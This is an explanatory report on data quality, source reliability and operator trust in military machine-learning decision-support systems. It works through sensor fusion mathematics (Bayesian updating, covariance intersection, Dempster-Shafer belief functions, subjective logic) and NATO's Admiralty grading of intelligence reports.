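# Trust and data quality in military machine learning systems with human operators

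## What data quality and data trust mean in a military system

Machine learning software learns its rules from examples, whereas older programs follow rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use it to find objects in pictures and radar returns, combine reports from many sensors and propose what to do next. Usually an officer or analyst reviews the output and approves or rejects it. Software that organises data and proposes options to a person who decides is called a decision support system. That person often does not see the raw data. The screen shows a symbol on a map, a label and maybe a number, and their worth depends on data that other people and machines collected, labelled, sent and stored.

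The US military already works this way on a large scale. Its Maven Smart System, a Palantir product built around a digital map, was in use in every US regional command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In April 2026 the Department of Defense approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to wider use of AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's account of internal documents.

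### From the sensor to the operator

Papers divide the path from sensor to decision into different stages. *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos, 2019), a primer for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists four: creation, collection, organisation and use. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (Blasch, Sung and colleagues, 2019) lists six, including data in transit, data at rest and data in display. An invented example helps show where failures can occur along this path. At 14:02 a drone films a truck on a road, and the truck may or may not be carrying a missile launcher.

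The camera turns light into a grid of numbers, and the drone's computer adds a time and a location. Haze, vibration or a dirty lens can spoil the picture. The location depends on the drone's estimate of its own position and on the camera's angle. At a range of three kilometres, an error of one degree in that angle shifts the truck's recorded location by about 50 metres. The picture then travels over a radio link that may compress, delay or lose it.

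Next, a detection model, a program trained on many labelled pictures, draws a box around the truck and attaches a label and a confidence score, such as "launcher, 0.90". It can miss the truck or give it the wrong label with a high score. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the detections it scores at 0.90 are correct. A model that is well calibrated on test pictures may be poorly calibrated over another landscape or in another season. Such a change in conditions is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

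A single detection marks a possible object in one frame. Tracking software links detections from successive frames into a track, a running estimate of one object's existence, position and movement, and extrapolates between sightings. Suppose a truck was travelling at 15 metres per second, give or take 3, when it drove under some trees. One minute later, the software estimates that it has moved 900 metres, with an uncertainty of 180 metres either way from speed alone. If the driver stopped under the trees, the estimate is wrong by 900 metres. Trackers also confuse objects. When two trucks pass each other, for example, the software may transfer a "launcher" label from one to the other.

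Fusion means combining data from several sources into one estimate or picture. Suppose a ground radar shows something moving near the spot where a drone photographed a truck, and a villager has told a patrol that a launcher went by. Before treating these as three sources in agreement, the software has to work out whether they all concern the same truck. If it wrongly concludes that they do, it combines unrelated reports into one object and assigns that object too much confidence. The sources may also depend on each other. If the villager was repeating what a soldier had said about the drone's pictures, the system counts one observation twice. A common treatment for a doubtful source is discounting, which reduces the weight of its evidence before fusion according to its reliability, but somebody has to know that reliability first.

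The result goes into a database as a short entry: launcher, grid reference, 14:03. The entry may have no fields for the 0.90, the 180-metre margin or the villager. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people and programs have done to them since. Without it, nobody can trace a mistake back to the step that caused it. The truck also keeps moving, and at 15 metres per second it may be 3.6 kilometres from the recorded position by the time the entry is four minutes old.

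A red diamond on an operator's map, shown with a proposal to strike, can look the same whether it is based on three independent sightings from the last ten seconds or on weaker data. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An operator who rejects every output avoids automation bias but still does not rely on the system appropriately.

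Faults on this path are hard to spot from any one point along it. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports that engineers in automotive AI, whose systems have a similar chain, described defects that go unnoticed until they have passed through several stages that each look correct.

### Where the data come from and how they fail

The system in this example needed three bodies of data. One was the training data, the labelled pictures from which the detection model learned. A fault in these data becomes part of the model and is present on every mission, and watching the live picture will not reveal it. Automatic monitors may also miss it, since many of them compare live data with the training data, which contain the same fault. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch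 and Holmström Olsson, 2026), a review of 27 studies, concludes that such problems can stay difficult to detect during operation.

Live sensor data tend to fail locally and briefly. The next frame may be fine, but there is little time to catch the bad one. Stored reference data, such as target databases, maps, and lists of hospitals and schools, are typically wrong because they are out of date. An entry that was correct when written becomes wrong if the facts change and nobody updates it. An outdated entry can also make a false detection seem more credible, because both software and people check new observations against stored data.

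Any of these data can be unavailable, poor or deceptive. Unavailable data do not reach the system. Poor data are noisy, mislabelled, incomplete or old, but not because anyone intended harm. Deceptive data are meant to lead the system or its operator to a false conclusion.

| | Unavailable | Poor | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No pictures exist of the enemy's newest vehicle | Annotators labelled fuel trucks as launchers | An intruder adds or alters examples before training |
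| Live sensor data | The enemy jams the link, or no sensor covers the road | The frame is blurred or its clock is wrong | The enemy sets out an inflatable decoy |
| Stored reference data | Another agency keeps the file secret | The file shows a barracks that the army left years ago | An informant's lie sits in the file as fact |

The shortage of training data is close to permanent, since no army has a large labelled collection of images from a war that has not yet happened. Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that, because of data problems, autonomous systems cannot always perform as well in real use as they did in tests, and that some of their failures are inevitable but impossible to foresee.

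Satellite navigation shows why it helps to distinguish unavailable data from deceptive data. Jamming hides the signal in noise, and a receiver that cannot find its position can at least raise an alarm. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, and the receiver may keep reporting wrong positions without raising an alarm. The original 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists jamming, spoofing and decoys together among the causes of failure, but designers need different defences against them. They can handle missing data by adding another sensor or waiting, and noisy data by averaging or using better equipment. Averaging does little against an opponent who supplies the same false data to every sensor, and deceptive data may score very well for sharpness, completeness and age.

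Still, these categories overlap. A 2024 UK Government concept note on human-machine decision making warns that even plentiful, verified data can mislead people who do not know that something is missing, whether by accident or because an adversary has hidden it. For example, a camera cannot see a launcher that the enemy has hidden under a camouflage net, so the operator sees an empty road and no sign that data is missing. The note also distinguishes two kinds of deliberate corruption by where they enter the system. Data poisoning changes the training set, while adversarial examples are altered live inputs that could make a model mistake a weapon for a harmless object.

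### Quality, trustworthiness and trust

Data quality is how well data fit a given use, judged by measurable properties such as accuracy, completeness and age. For example, a position accurate to 200 metres is good enough for counting convoys but useless for aiming at one truck.

Data trustworthiness is how far checkable evidence justifies relying on given data for a given task at a given time. This follows the working definition Gopinath and colleagues put together from earlier literature. Trustworthiness can therefore fall while the data stay the same, for instance when technicians find a fault in other sensors from the same batch.

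Human trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system under uncertainty. The UK Government note uses an older definition by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. An operator who cannot check what the red diamond is based on is in this position. System trustworthiness is the broadest of the four terms and covers the data, model, software, hardware, governance, human oversight and operating environment.

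Each of the four can be present without the others. For example, an ally's drone might send the coordinates of a bridge, correct to within two metres, so the data have quality. The other three are missing if the coordinates come with no record of who measured them or when, the software that handles them is untested, and the operator ignores them.

In a different version of this case, the file has a valid signature and a full history, and the drone passed its check that morning, but a hard landing has since knocked the camera and put the coordinates off by 300 metres. Everything anyone could check supports relying on the data, so they are trustworthy despite their poor quality. The operator is still reluctant to rely on them because of a false alarm last week, and the software remains untested.

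Human trust can exist on its own, as when an operator, after a quiet month, approves a year-old position of unknown origin from faulty software without checking it. System trustworthiness can also exist on its own. For example, a well-tested system receives wrong coordinates with no history, detects that the history is missing and greys out the symbol, but a newcomer who does not trust the system overrules it.

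So a high score for data quality cannot by itself establish the rest, as Gopinath and colleagues also state. A strike may be least justified when human trust is high and nobody has examined the other three.

### The source and the report

Source reliability is how dependable the sensor, person or organisation supplying the data is. Information credibility is how likely a particular report is to be true, whoever supplied it. A reliable source can give a report that is hard to believe, as when a villager who has been right five times running describes a launcher on a road that a flood closed last week. A report from an anonymous caller, whose reliability is unknown, can be credible if the truck it describes also appears in a satellite picture. Armed forces therefore grade the two separately, commonly with a letter for the source and a number for the report.

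Under US intelligence standards, analysts should describe both the reliability of a source and the quality of its report. Blasch and colleagues take several factors from these standards. A source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise affect its reliability, while accuracy, completeness and timeliness relate more to the report itself. Possible deception affects both, because an enemy can feed a false report to an honest source.

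For machines, data quality similarly divides into source quality (origin, sensor condition, handling) and content quality (whether the values and labels suit the task). A source problem can later look like a content problem, as when a sensor wears out and produces inaccurate readings. If engineers correct only the readings, the sensor keeps wearing out. Discounting weighs evidence by its source, so an absurd report from an excellent source enters fusion at nearly full weight unless something else checks the report.

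### Human in the loop and human on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve a system's output before anyone or anything acts on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to categories in US weapons policy. A semi-autonomous weapon (in the loop) engages only targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. A human-supervised weapon (on the loop) can engage targets on its own, but an operator can monitor and halt it. A weapon with the human out of the loop needs no further intervention after activation.

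"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are shorthand. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the policy's 2023 revision, noted that "human in the loop" never appears in Defense Department policy. The hardware doesn't determine which phrase applies, either. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but in 2023 the company's chief executive described a practice in which the operator makes the final decision on each target.

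The two arrangements give a person different views of the data. An operator in the loop looks at one proposal at a time and may be able to call up the picture behind it. Nothing happens without approval, but the operator judges only what the system proposes, so a launcher that the model missed never comes up for approval. The training data and the reports that fusion discarded are not normally on the screen either. An operator on the loop watches the status of a process, perhaps of several at once, and has to spot a bad engagement in time to halt it. The engagement goes ahead unless the operator intervenes, and if the link drops, the operator can neither see nor stop anything.

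Data can also go out of date after a person approves an action based on it. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation scouts detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. A person was in the loop, but the information they acted on was no longer accurate. An article in War on the Rocks objects to terms like "in the loop" altogether because they falsely imply continuous human oversight. That objection seems right for cases like this one, but the terms are still useful for describing whether a system needs a person's approval before it acts.

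Current rules mostly do not specify what operators must be able to see about the data. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on system status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, but those personnel need not be the operators, and the interface clause does not require the system to show how old the data are or where they came from. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British policy as asking for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO as asking for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies what the person must be able to see.

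The US directive covers only weapon systems, so a map that just proposes targets may fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers have studied these problems with very different methods, and results from one are a poor substitute for results from another. A proof about fusion holds for every source that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether a real informant meets them. Studies in which people grade the same reports measure how much the graders agree, but graders can agree and still be wrong. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the truth about every source, which nobody does in the field, and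 can therefore measure exactly how well a method finds the bad ones, but only against enemy tactics the programmer thought of.

Laboratory tests can measure how much accuracy a particular model loses when its data is damaged in a particular way. Security research relies more on demonstration. One successful attack proves that the attack is possible, but leaves open whether an enemy could get the access it needs. Testing whether a warning on the display causes operators to catch more errors requires an experiment with operators, and volunteers at a desk may not behave like a crew under fire.

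Records, audits and interviews show what organisations do in practice, as far as they write it down and release it. Case reports can establish that a chain of errors happened, and sometimes how it happened. They can't show how often decisions based on bad data cause harm, because nobody counts the ones that did no harm.

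## What the mathematics of fusion says about unreliable sources

Fusion theory covers only how strongly to believe something, given several reports and a figure for how reliable each source is. The answers are exact, and most need only school arithmetic, so a reader can work out how much one wrong assumption about a source changes the result.

### Bayesian fusion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Suppose an object on a road is equally likely to be hostile or harmless, so the odds that it is hostile are 1 to 1. A sensor raises an alarm for 90% of hostile objects and 10% of harmless ones, so an alarm is nine times as likely from a hostile object as from a harmless one. If the sensor raises an alarm, the odds are multiplied by nine and become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If a second sensor with the same performance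 and unrelated errors also raises an alarm, the odds become 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%.

The probability that an object is hostile before any alarm matters as much as the sensor does. On a road where one object in a hundred is hostile, one alarm raises that probability to only about 8%, and two independent alarms raise it to 45%.

Armed forces use Bayesian data fusion to identify targets. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes a process that assigns reports from radar and from receivers of enemy emissions to a track, then converts each sensor's declaration into a likelihood for each possible type of object. For many sensors, the software makes a yes-or-no decision before this conversion about whether the sensor declared anything, so a marginal detection and a clear one may look the same afterward.

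If the second alarm is a copy of the first, relayed through another headquarters, it would have arrived whether the object was hostile or not. It therefore multiplies the odds by one, and the probability should stay at 90%. A system that counts the copy as a new observation shows 98.8%, so its operator expects about one false alarm in 82 but gets one in ten. Only the copy's provenance can reveal the error.

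Suppose a sensor is right 90% of the time when it works, but it works only 80% of the time and otherwise reports "alarm" or "no alarm" at random with equal probability. A hostile object then sets off an alarm with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and a harmless one with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If hostile and harmless objects are equally likely beforehand, the probability that an object is hostile after one alarm is 82%, compared with 90% for a sensor that always works.

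The probability that an object is hostile depends on what the sensor does when it fails, as well as on how often it works, here 80% of the time. If a faulty sensor sticks on "alarm", one alarm gives a probability of 77%. A second alarm from the same sensor raises this to 80%, but after ten in a row it falls to 71%. A working sensor would probably have missed a hostile object at least once in ten looks, so an unbroken run of alarms suggests a fault. If an enemy instead controls the feed for the other 20% of the time and reverses every report, one alarm gives 74%. If the enemy controlled the feed more than half the time, an alarm would be evidence that the object is harmless.

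### Double counting in a network

Copying similarly damages estimates of position. Engineers describe the uncertainty of such an estimate by its variance, the average squared error, and call one divided by the variance its information. When the errors in several estimates are independent, their information adds up. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two independent estimates with variance 1 combine into one with variance 0.5. If both contain the same error, the second estimate adds nothing, so a variance of 0.5 is unjustified.

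In practice, two estimates usually share some of their data. Suppose two command posts are locating the same truck. Each has its own sighting, with a typical error of 100 metres, and both also use a drone sighting of the same quality. Each post's estimate then has a typical error of 71 metres. Combining the two estimates as if they were independent counts the drone sighting twice and gives a typical error of 50 metres, but three sightings can reduce the error only to 58 metres.

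Shared reports are only one way errors become correlated. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, describe two more. Sensors may interfere with each other, which correlates their noise. Two trackers that never communicate also make correlated errors because they follow the same object. If the truck swerves in a way neither tracker predicted, both are wrong in the same direction. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, adds reuse of the same stored map, which must be common in military systems.

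Networks can make a fused estimate overconfident, because a report can travel in a circle and be counted again as new data. Engineers call this data incest. Suppose two aircraft start with the same estimate of a target's position, with an error of 100 metres, and repeatedly exchange estimates and combine them as if they were independent. The calculated information (the inverse of the variance) doubles every round, so after ten rounds the calculated error is about 3 metres, even though neither aircraft has measured the target again. Because trackers weight new data against their current confidence, a new measurement with a 100-metre error would then get a weight of only about one part in a thousand.

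Forsling and colleagues show the effect of double counting in a simulation where a car and a truck track a van approaching a junction and exchange their estimates. Naive fusion, which treats the estimates as independent, works fairly well at first. As the double counting builds up, the car's estimate becomes too confident, and when the van turns left, the estimated path overshoots. This is only one example, though they consider it typical.

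Fighter aircraft that share information also risk using it twice. *Estimation and Prediction for Advanced Situational Awareness* (Lennartsson, Sjanic and Hendeby, 2025), a research plan from Linköping University and the aircraft maker Saab, asks how an aircraft can be sure to avoid this, and calls the problem inherently difficult. The obvious remedy is to record who has already used which information, but Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, in *Decentralized Data Fusion*, consider this cumbersome in general and sometimes impossible. The 2009 edition of *STANAG 4162*, NATO's standard for combining identification data, had a chapter on options for fusing sources that depend on each other. That edition has since been replaced.

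### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection is a cautious rule for merging two estimates when nobody knows how their errors are related. Let x₁ and x₂ be the estimates and P₁ and P₂ their covariance matrices, which extend variance to several dimensions. The merged estimate x and its covariance P are:

P⁻¹ = ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹

x = P [ω P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹ x₂]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually picks the value that makes P smallest. Naive fusion uses the same formulas without the weights. Because the weights sum to one, information that the two estimates share counts exactly once, but information that only one of them has counts for less than it should. For the two command posts, the rule gives 71 metres, the same as either post had alone. This is safe, but worse than the 58 metres that full knowledge would allow.

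Covariance intersection improves the estimate more when the sources are weak in different directions. Suppose one sensor is accurate to 10 metres east–west and 100 metres north–south, and the reverse is true of another. Combining them with covariance intersection gives an accuracy of about 14 metres in both directions. If the errors were known to be independent, the sensors could be combined to give 10 metres.

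In *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove that no rule can give a tighter safe bound than the formula for two estimates whose correlation is unknown. They draw each estimate's covariance as an ellipse around a common centre. Whatever the true correlation is, the best possible merged ellipse lies inside the overlap of the two, and the ellipses for all possible correlations together fill that overlap. A safe bound therefore has to cover the whole overlap, and the formula produces the tightest ellipses that do. Any rule that gives a smaller uncertainty must be overconfident for some correlations. The proof doesn't extend to three or more estimates. In the paper's counterexample, the usual extension of the formula gives a circle of radius 0.69, although one of radius 0.58 would cover the overlap.

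The usual complaint is that the rule is too pessimistic. *State Estimation* (2026) objects that the rule cannot use independent information in the data. Assuming partial knowledge would often be more realistic than assuming none or full knowledge, but Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, describe the case of no knowledge as mature and cases of partial knowledge as still under active research.

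Covariance intersection protects against hidden copying but not against false precision, which is the more important limit when sources are unreliable. Its guarantee holds only if no source understates its own uncertainty. For example, a drone might report a single coordinate with an error of 50 metres while a spoofed feed reports a different value with an error of 5 metres. The rule minimises the fused variance P, so it gives all the weight to the spoofed feed and discards the drone's report.

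### Belief functions and discounting

A probability of 50% can mean that a lot of evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence at all. The theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book, distinguishes these cases. A source distributes a total mass of 1 over single answers or sets of answers. Mass on the set "hostile or harmless" represents ignorance. Belief in "hostile" is the mass committed to it, and its plausibility is all the mass that does not contradict it.

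This appeals to people who design displays for operators. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that evidence for identifying targets is often sparse and that an automated system must convey its ignorance to the person deciding. Peri's *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* describes a testbed that the same laboratory built with funding from the US Navy's research office. The testbed identifies aircraft types with both Bayesian and belief-function methods.

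Shafer's discounting is the usual way to account for a source's reliability. It multiplies every mass by the reliability α, a number from 0 to 1, and adds the remainder to ignorance. If a sensor assigns 0.9 to "hostile" and 0.1 to ignorance, a reliability of 0.8 lowers belief in "hostile" to 0.72 and raises the mass on ignorance to 0.28. The plausibility of "hostile" stays at 1 because no mass is assigned to "not hostile".

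If the sensor had assigned its remaining 0.1 to "harmless" instead, discounting would give 0.72 hostile, 0.08 harmless and 0.20 ignorance. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two answers, a common step before a decision, gives an 82% probability of "hostile". Bayesian calculation gives the same probability for a sensor that works 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, but the belief function also shows that a fifth of the mass rests on no evidence.

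Dempster's rule combines two sources. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever the two answers have in common:

m(X) = [sum of m₁(Y) × m₂(Z) over all pairs Y, Z whose overlap is X] / (1 − κ)

Here κ is the sum of the mass products for pairs of answers that have nothing in common, and dividing by 1 − κ makes the remaining masses sum to 1 again. If two sensors each assign 0.72 to "hostile" and 0.28 to ignorance, the combined mass on "hostile" is 0.92.

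They give 0.92 even if one is a copy of the other, so using belief functions does not prevent double counting. Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, says the rule mainly assumes that the sources are independent and reliable. For dependent sources, he requires a rule that returns the same masses when it combines two identical sets of masses. Simple averaging does this, but he warns that it can lead to errors when the sources conflict strongly.

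### Zadeh's example

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. As *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Neutrosophy* retells it, two doctors agree that a patient has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One puts 0.99 on meningitis, the other puts 0.99 on concussion, and each leaves 0.01 for a tumour. Let the same numbers describe a camera and a radar observing a vehicle that is a launcher (A), a fuel truck (B) or a crane (C). The products are:

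| | Radar: B, 0.99 | Radar: C, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera: A, 0.99** | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
| **Camera: C, 0.01** | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, C |

Only one product remains, the 0.0001 for a crane. Dividing it by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1, so the combined result is certainty that the vehicle is a crane, which both sources had considered very unlikely. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) points out that the result is the same for any positive values the sources give to the crane, so one in a million from each would have been enough.

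Discounting changes this completely. With a reliability of 0.9, the camera assigns 0.891 to A, 0.009 to C and 0.1 to ignorance, and the radar assigns the same values with B in place of A. The camera's belief in A is compatible with the radar's ignorance, so A keeps 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891. B keeps the same amount, C gets 0.0019 and ignorance gets 0.01. After division by their total of 0.19, A and B have about 0.47 each, C has 0.01 and ignorance has 0.05. Even at a reliability of 0.99, C falls to 0.015.

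Other authors have preferred to replace the rule. Their proposals differ mainly in where the conflicting mass goes:

| Method | Result for the camera and radar |
|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | C: 1 |
| Yager's rule, conflict goes to ignorance | Ignorance: 0.9999; C: 0.0001 |
| Dubois and Prade's rule, conflict goes to "one or the other" | A or B: 0.98; A or C: 0.01; B or C: 0.01; C: 0.0001 |
| Averaging | A: 0.495; B: 0.495; C: 0.01 |
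| Discounting at 0.9, then Dempster's rule | A: 0.47; B: 0.47; C: 0.01; ignorance: 0.05 |

Researchers still dispute whether the fault lies in the rule or in the inputs. The sharpest critics support Dezert–Smarandache theory (DSmT), a rival framework. Defenders of Dempster's rule often say that users should check the level of conflict before they accept a result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that there is no theoretical basis for choosing a threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, users would accept a result at a conflict of 0.6999 and reject it at 0.7001. Rolf Haenni, who defends the rule, has argued that Zadeh's example is misleading. *DSmT* argues that he solved a modified version and left the original problem open.

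That reply is weak, since anyone who blames the inputs will have to change them. The original inputs are also extreme, because the camera puts no mass on a fuel truck and the radar puts none on a launcher. If both are perfectly reliable, the vehicle cannot be either, and only the crane is left. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the likelihoods contain the same zeros, so Zadeh's example does not show an error peculiar to Dempster's rule. It mostly shows what happens when someone treats two contradictory sources as infallible. Daniel's list of frequently misunderstood aspects of combining beliefs likewise includes the dependence of inputs, the reliability of their sources and the conflicts between them.

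The critics are right, though, that dividing by 1 − κ removes the conflict from the output. An operator sees "crane, 1.00" and has no sign that the sources contradicted each other almost completely. Displaying κ would help, but κ is a poor measure of disagreement. Two sources that both put 0.5 on A and 0.5 on B agree perfectly and still produce a κ of 0.5. Martin makes the general point and adds that κ tends to grow with the number of sources. He advises working out which assumptions hold and choosing a rule that fits them, since no rule is best everywhere. That seems sensible for a designer with time to study the sources, but less useful for a system that receives reports from unfamiliar ones.

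### Opinions and chains of informants

Military reports often pass through several people before anyone enters them in a system. Subjective logic, a method Audun Jøsang developed from belief functions, can represent such chains. It expresses an opinion about a statement as four numbers: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a base rate a. The first three sum to 1. The base rate is the probability the statement would have without any evidence. The overall probability is b + a × u.

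Opinions about a source can come from its track record. The method represents an opinion by amounts of supporting, opposing and uncertain evidence, and fixes the uncertain amount at 2 (*Trust Assessment in Online Social Networks*, 2019). If a patrol has checked eight of a villager's reports and found them all true, belief in the villager is 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8, disbelief is 0 and uncertainty is 0.2. If the patrol had checked 80 reports and found them all true, uncertainty would fall to about 0.02.

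To discount a report, subjective logic multiplies the source's belief and disbelief in the statement by the listener's belief in the source. Everything else becomes uncertainty. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the formula, for A's trust in B and B's opinion about x:

(b_AB × b_x, b_AB × d_x, d_AB + u_AB + b_AB × u_x, a_x)

Suppose the villager's opinion that a passing truck was a launcher has belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1. The patrol leader's opinion then has belief 0.72 and uncertainty 0.28, the same as with Shafer's discounting. If a captain trusts the patrol leader at 0.8, and headquarters trusts the captain at 0.8, belief drops to 0.58 and then to 0.46. Uncertainty rises by the same amount at each step, while disbelief stays at zero. As uncertainty rises, the base rate has more effect on the overall probability. At headquarters, that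 probability is 73% if half of such trucks are launchers, but 51% if one in ten is.

*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) explains that only the last link in a chain of trust should express trust in someone's ability to do the job itself, which here means recognising a launcher. The earlier links should express trust in someone's ability to judge other sources. A captain may think highly of the patrol leader's eyesight but poorly of his choice of informants, and only his choice of informants matters for this chain.

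The same paper notes that discounting before fusion and discounting after it give different results. Suppose two villagers independently give the patrol leader the same 0.9 opinion, and he passes both on to the captain unchanged. If the captain fuses the two reports and then discounts the result for the patrol leader, belief is 0.76. If he discounts each report and then fuses them, it is 0.84. The higher figure is wrong because both reports depend on the same patrol leader, but the calculation treats his reliability as independent for each report. This is double counting again, this time of a person rather than a sighting. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies subjective logic to neural networks, describes several kinds of fusion, with the choice depending on whether the sources are correlated.

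The discounting formula is also disputed because it treats a known liar as someone who knows nothing. If the listener's disbelief in the source is 1, the report has no effect. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) examines an alternative in which distrust of the source turns into disbelief in the statement. If a listener half believes and half disbelieves a source that is certain of something, the standard formula gives 0.5 belief and 0.5 uncertainty, while the alternative gives 0.5 belief and 0.5 disbelief. The standard version suits an informant who guesses, and the alternative is closer to an enemy agent who reverses the truth, but a user cannot work out from the algebra which kind of source they have.

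### Where the reliability figure comes from

All these methods except covariance intersection need someone to supply a number for the reliability of each source, and the result can depend heavily on it. If the camera in the earlier example has a reliability of 0.9 and the radar 0.5, Dempster's rule gives 0.81 for a launcher and 0.09 for a fuel truck. If the two reliabilities are swapped and the sensors' reports stay the same, the rule gives 0.81 for a fuel truck.

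Small errors in estimating a sensor's reliability can matter too. Suppose a commander requires an 80% probability that an object is hostile. One report from the alarm sensor described at the beginning reaches that level only if the sensor works at least 75% of the time. If technicians have inspected it 20 times and found it working 16 times, the best estimate of its reliability is 80%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The probability that the object is hostile then lies between 73% and 87%, so the commander cannot tell from the inspections whether the report meets the requirement.

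Many sources have been inspected fewer than twenty times. Martin writes that designers can sometimes learn reliability from a table of a classifier's past successes and errors, but that in many applications they cannot do this for each source. They can instead estimate reliability from live data, for instance by rating a source lower when it disagrees with the others, but this works badly if the others are copying each other.

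Even a well-measured reliability figure is based on past reports, and a human source can choose when to fail. An informant who wants to deceive a patrol can first give it eight true reports. When he then lies, the patrol's opinion of him is 0.8 belief, 0.2 uncertainty and 0 disbelief.

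## Studies of how people grade reports before they are combined

The fusion formulas require a number for each source's reliability, but intelligence staff in NATO countries grade each source with a letter and each report with a digit. They use the Admiralty code, which Britain's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted.

### The scale and the rule of independence

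| Letter | Source reliability | Digit | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, fully reliable record | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, mostly valid reports | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, fits other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: doubts, some valid reports | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, fits some other information |
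| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, some valid reports | 4 | Doubtful: unconfirmed, possible, no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a record of invalid reports | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) quotes NATO doctrine, under which the two grades "must be considered independently of each other". An officer should not give a report a worse digit because its source is poor, or give a source a better letter because this particular report looks right.

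Suppose a shopkeeper in a river town phones an army post at 06:10 and says that three large drones have just flown south. The officer on duty first looks up the shopkeeper's record. The shopkeeper has phoned ten times before, and patrols managed to check eight of the calls. Seven were right, and in the other the shopkeeper had mistaken a crop sprayer for a drone. The record is mostly valid, with a minor doubt about competence, so the officer grades the source B. The officer then grades the report separately from its source. Drones flew down the same valley twice that week, so the report is consistent with earlier information, but nobody else has reported this flight. The officer therefore grades the report 2 and sends it out as B2.

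If a radar downstream then records three slow objects on the same line, the digit becomes 1. If a baker phones to report the same thing, the officer must find out whether the baker saw the drones or heard about them from the shopkeeper, because only an independent source counts as confirmation. If the radar covered that stretch of river at the right height and recorded nothing, the digit becomes 5. The letter stays at B, at least until someone updates the shopkeeper's record.

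If the call had come from an unknown number, the letter would be F, which is not a lower grade than E, because E requires a record of bad reports. A 6 is right when the officer has nothing to compare the report with, for example if the caller says the drones landed in a quarry where the army has no patrols, sensors or earlier reports. But the definitions overlap, because grade 4 also covers subjects on which there is no other information, so one careful officer could write 4 and another 6.

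### Whether the two grades stay separate

In practice the letter and the digit mostly match. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of those that did, 87% had a matching pair (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and B2 alone made up 74%.

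Icard gives the counts behind these percentages. Of 695 graded reports, 75 had a better grade for the source than for the content, and only 12 had a better grade for the content. Nobody graded a report as confirmed if its source was below B. Nobody used B5, which would have been the grade for the shopkeeper's call if the radar had recorded nothing.

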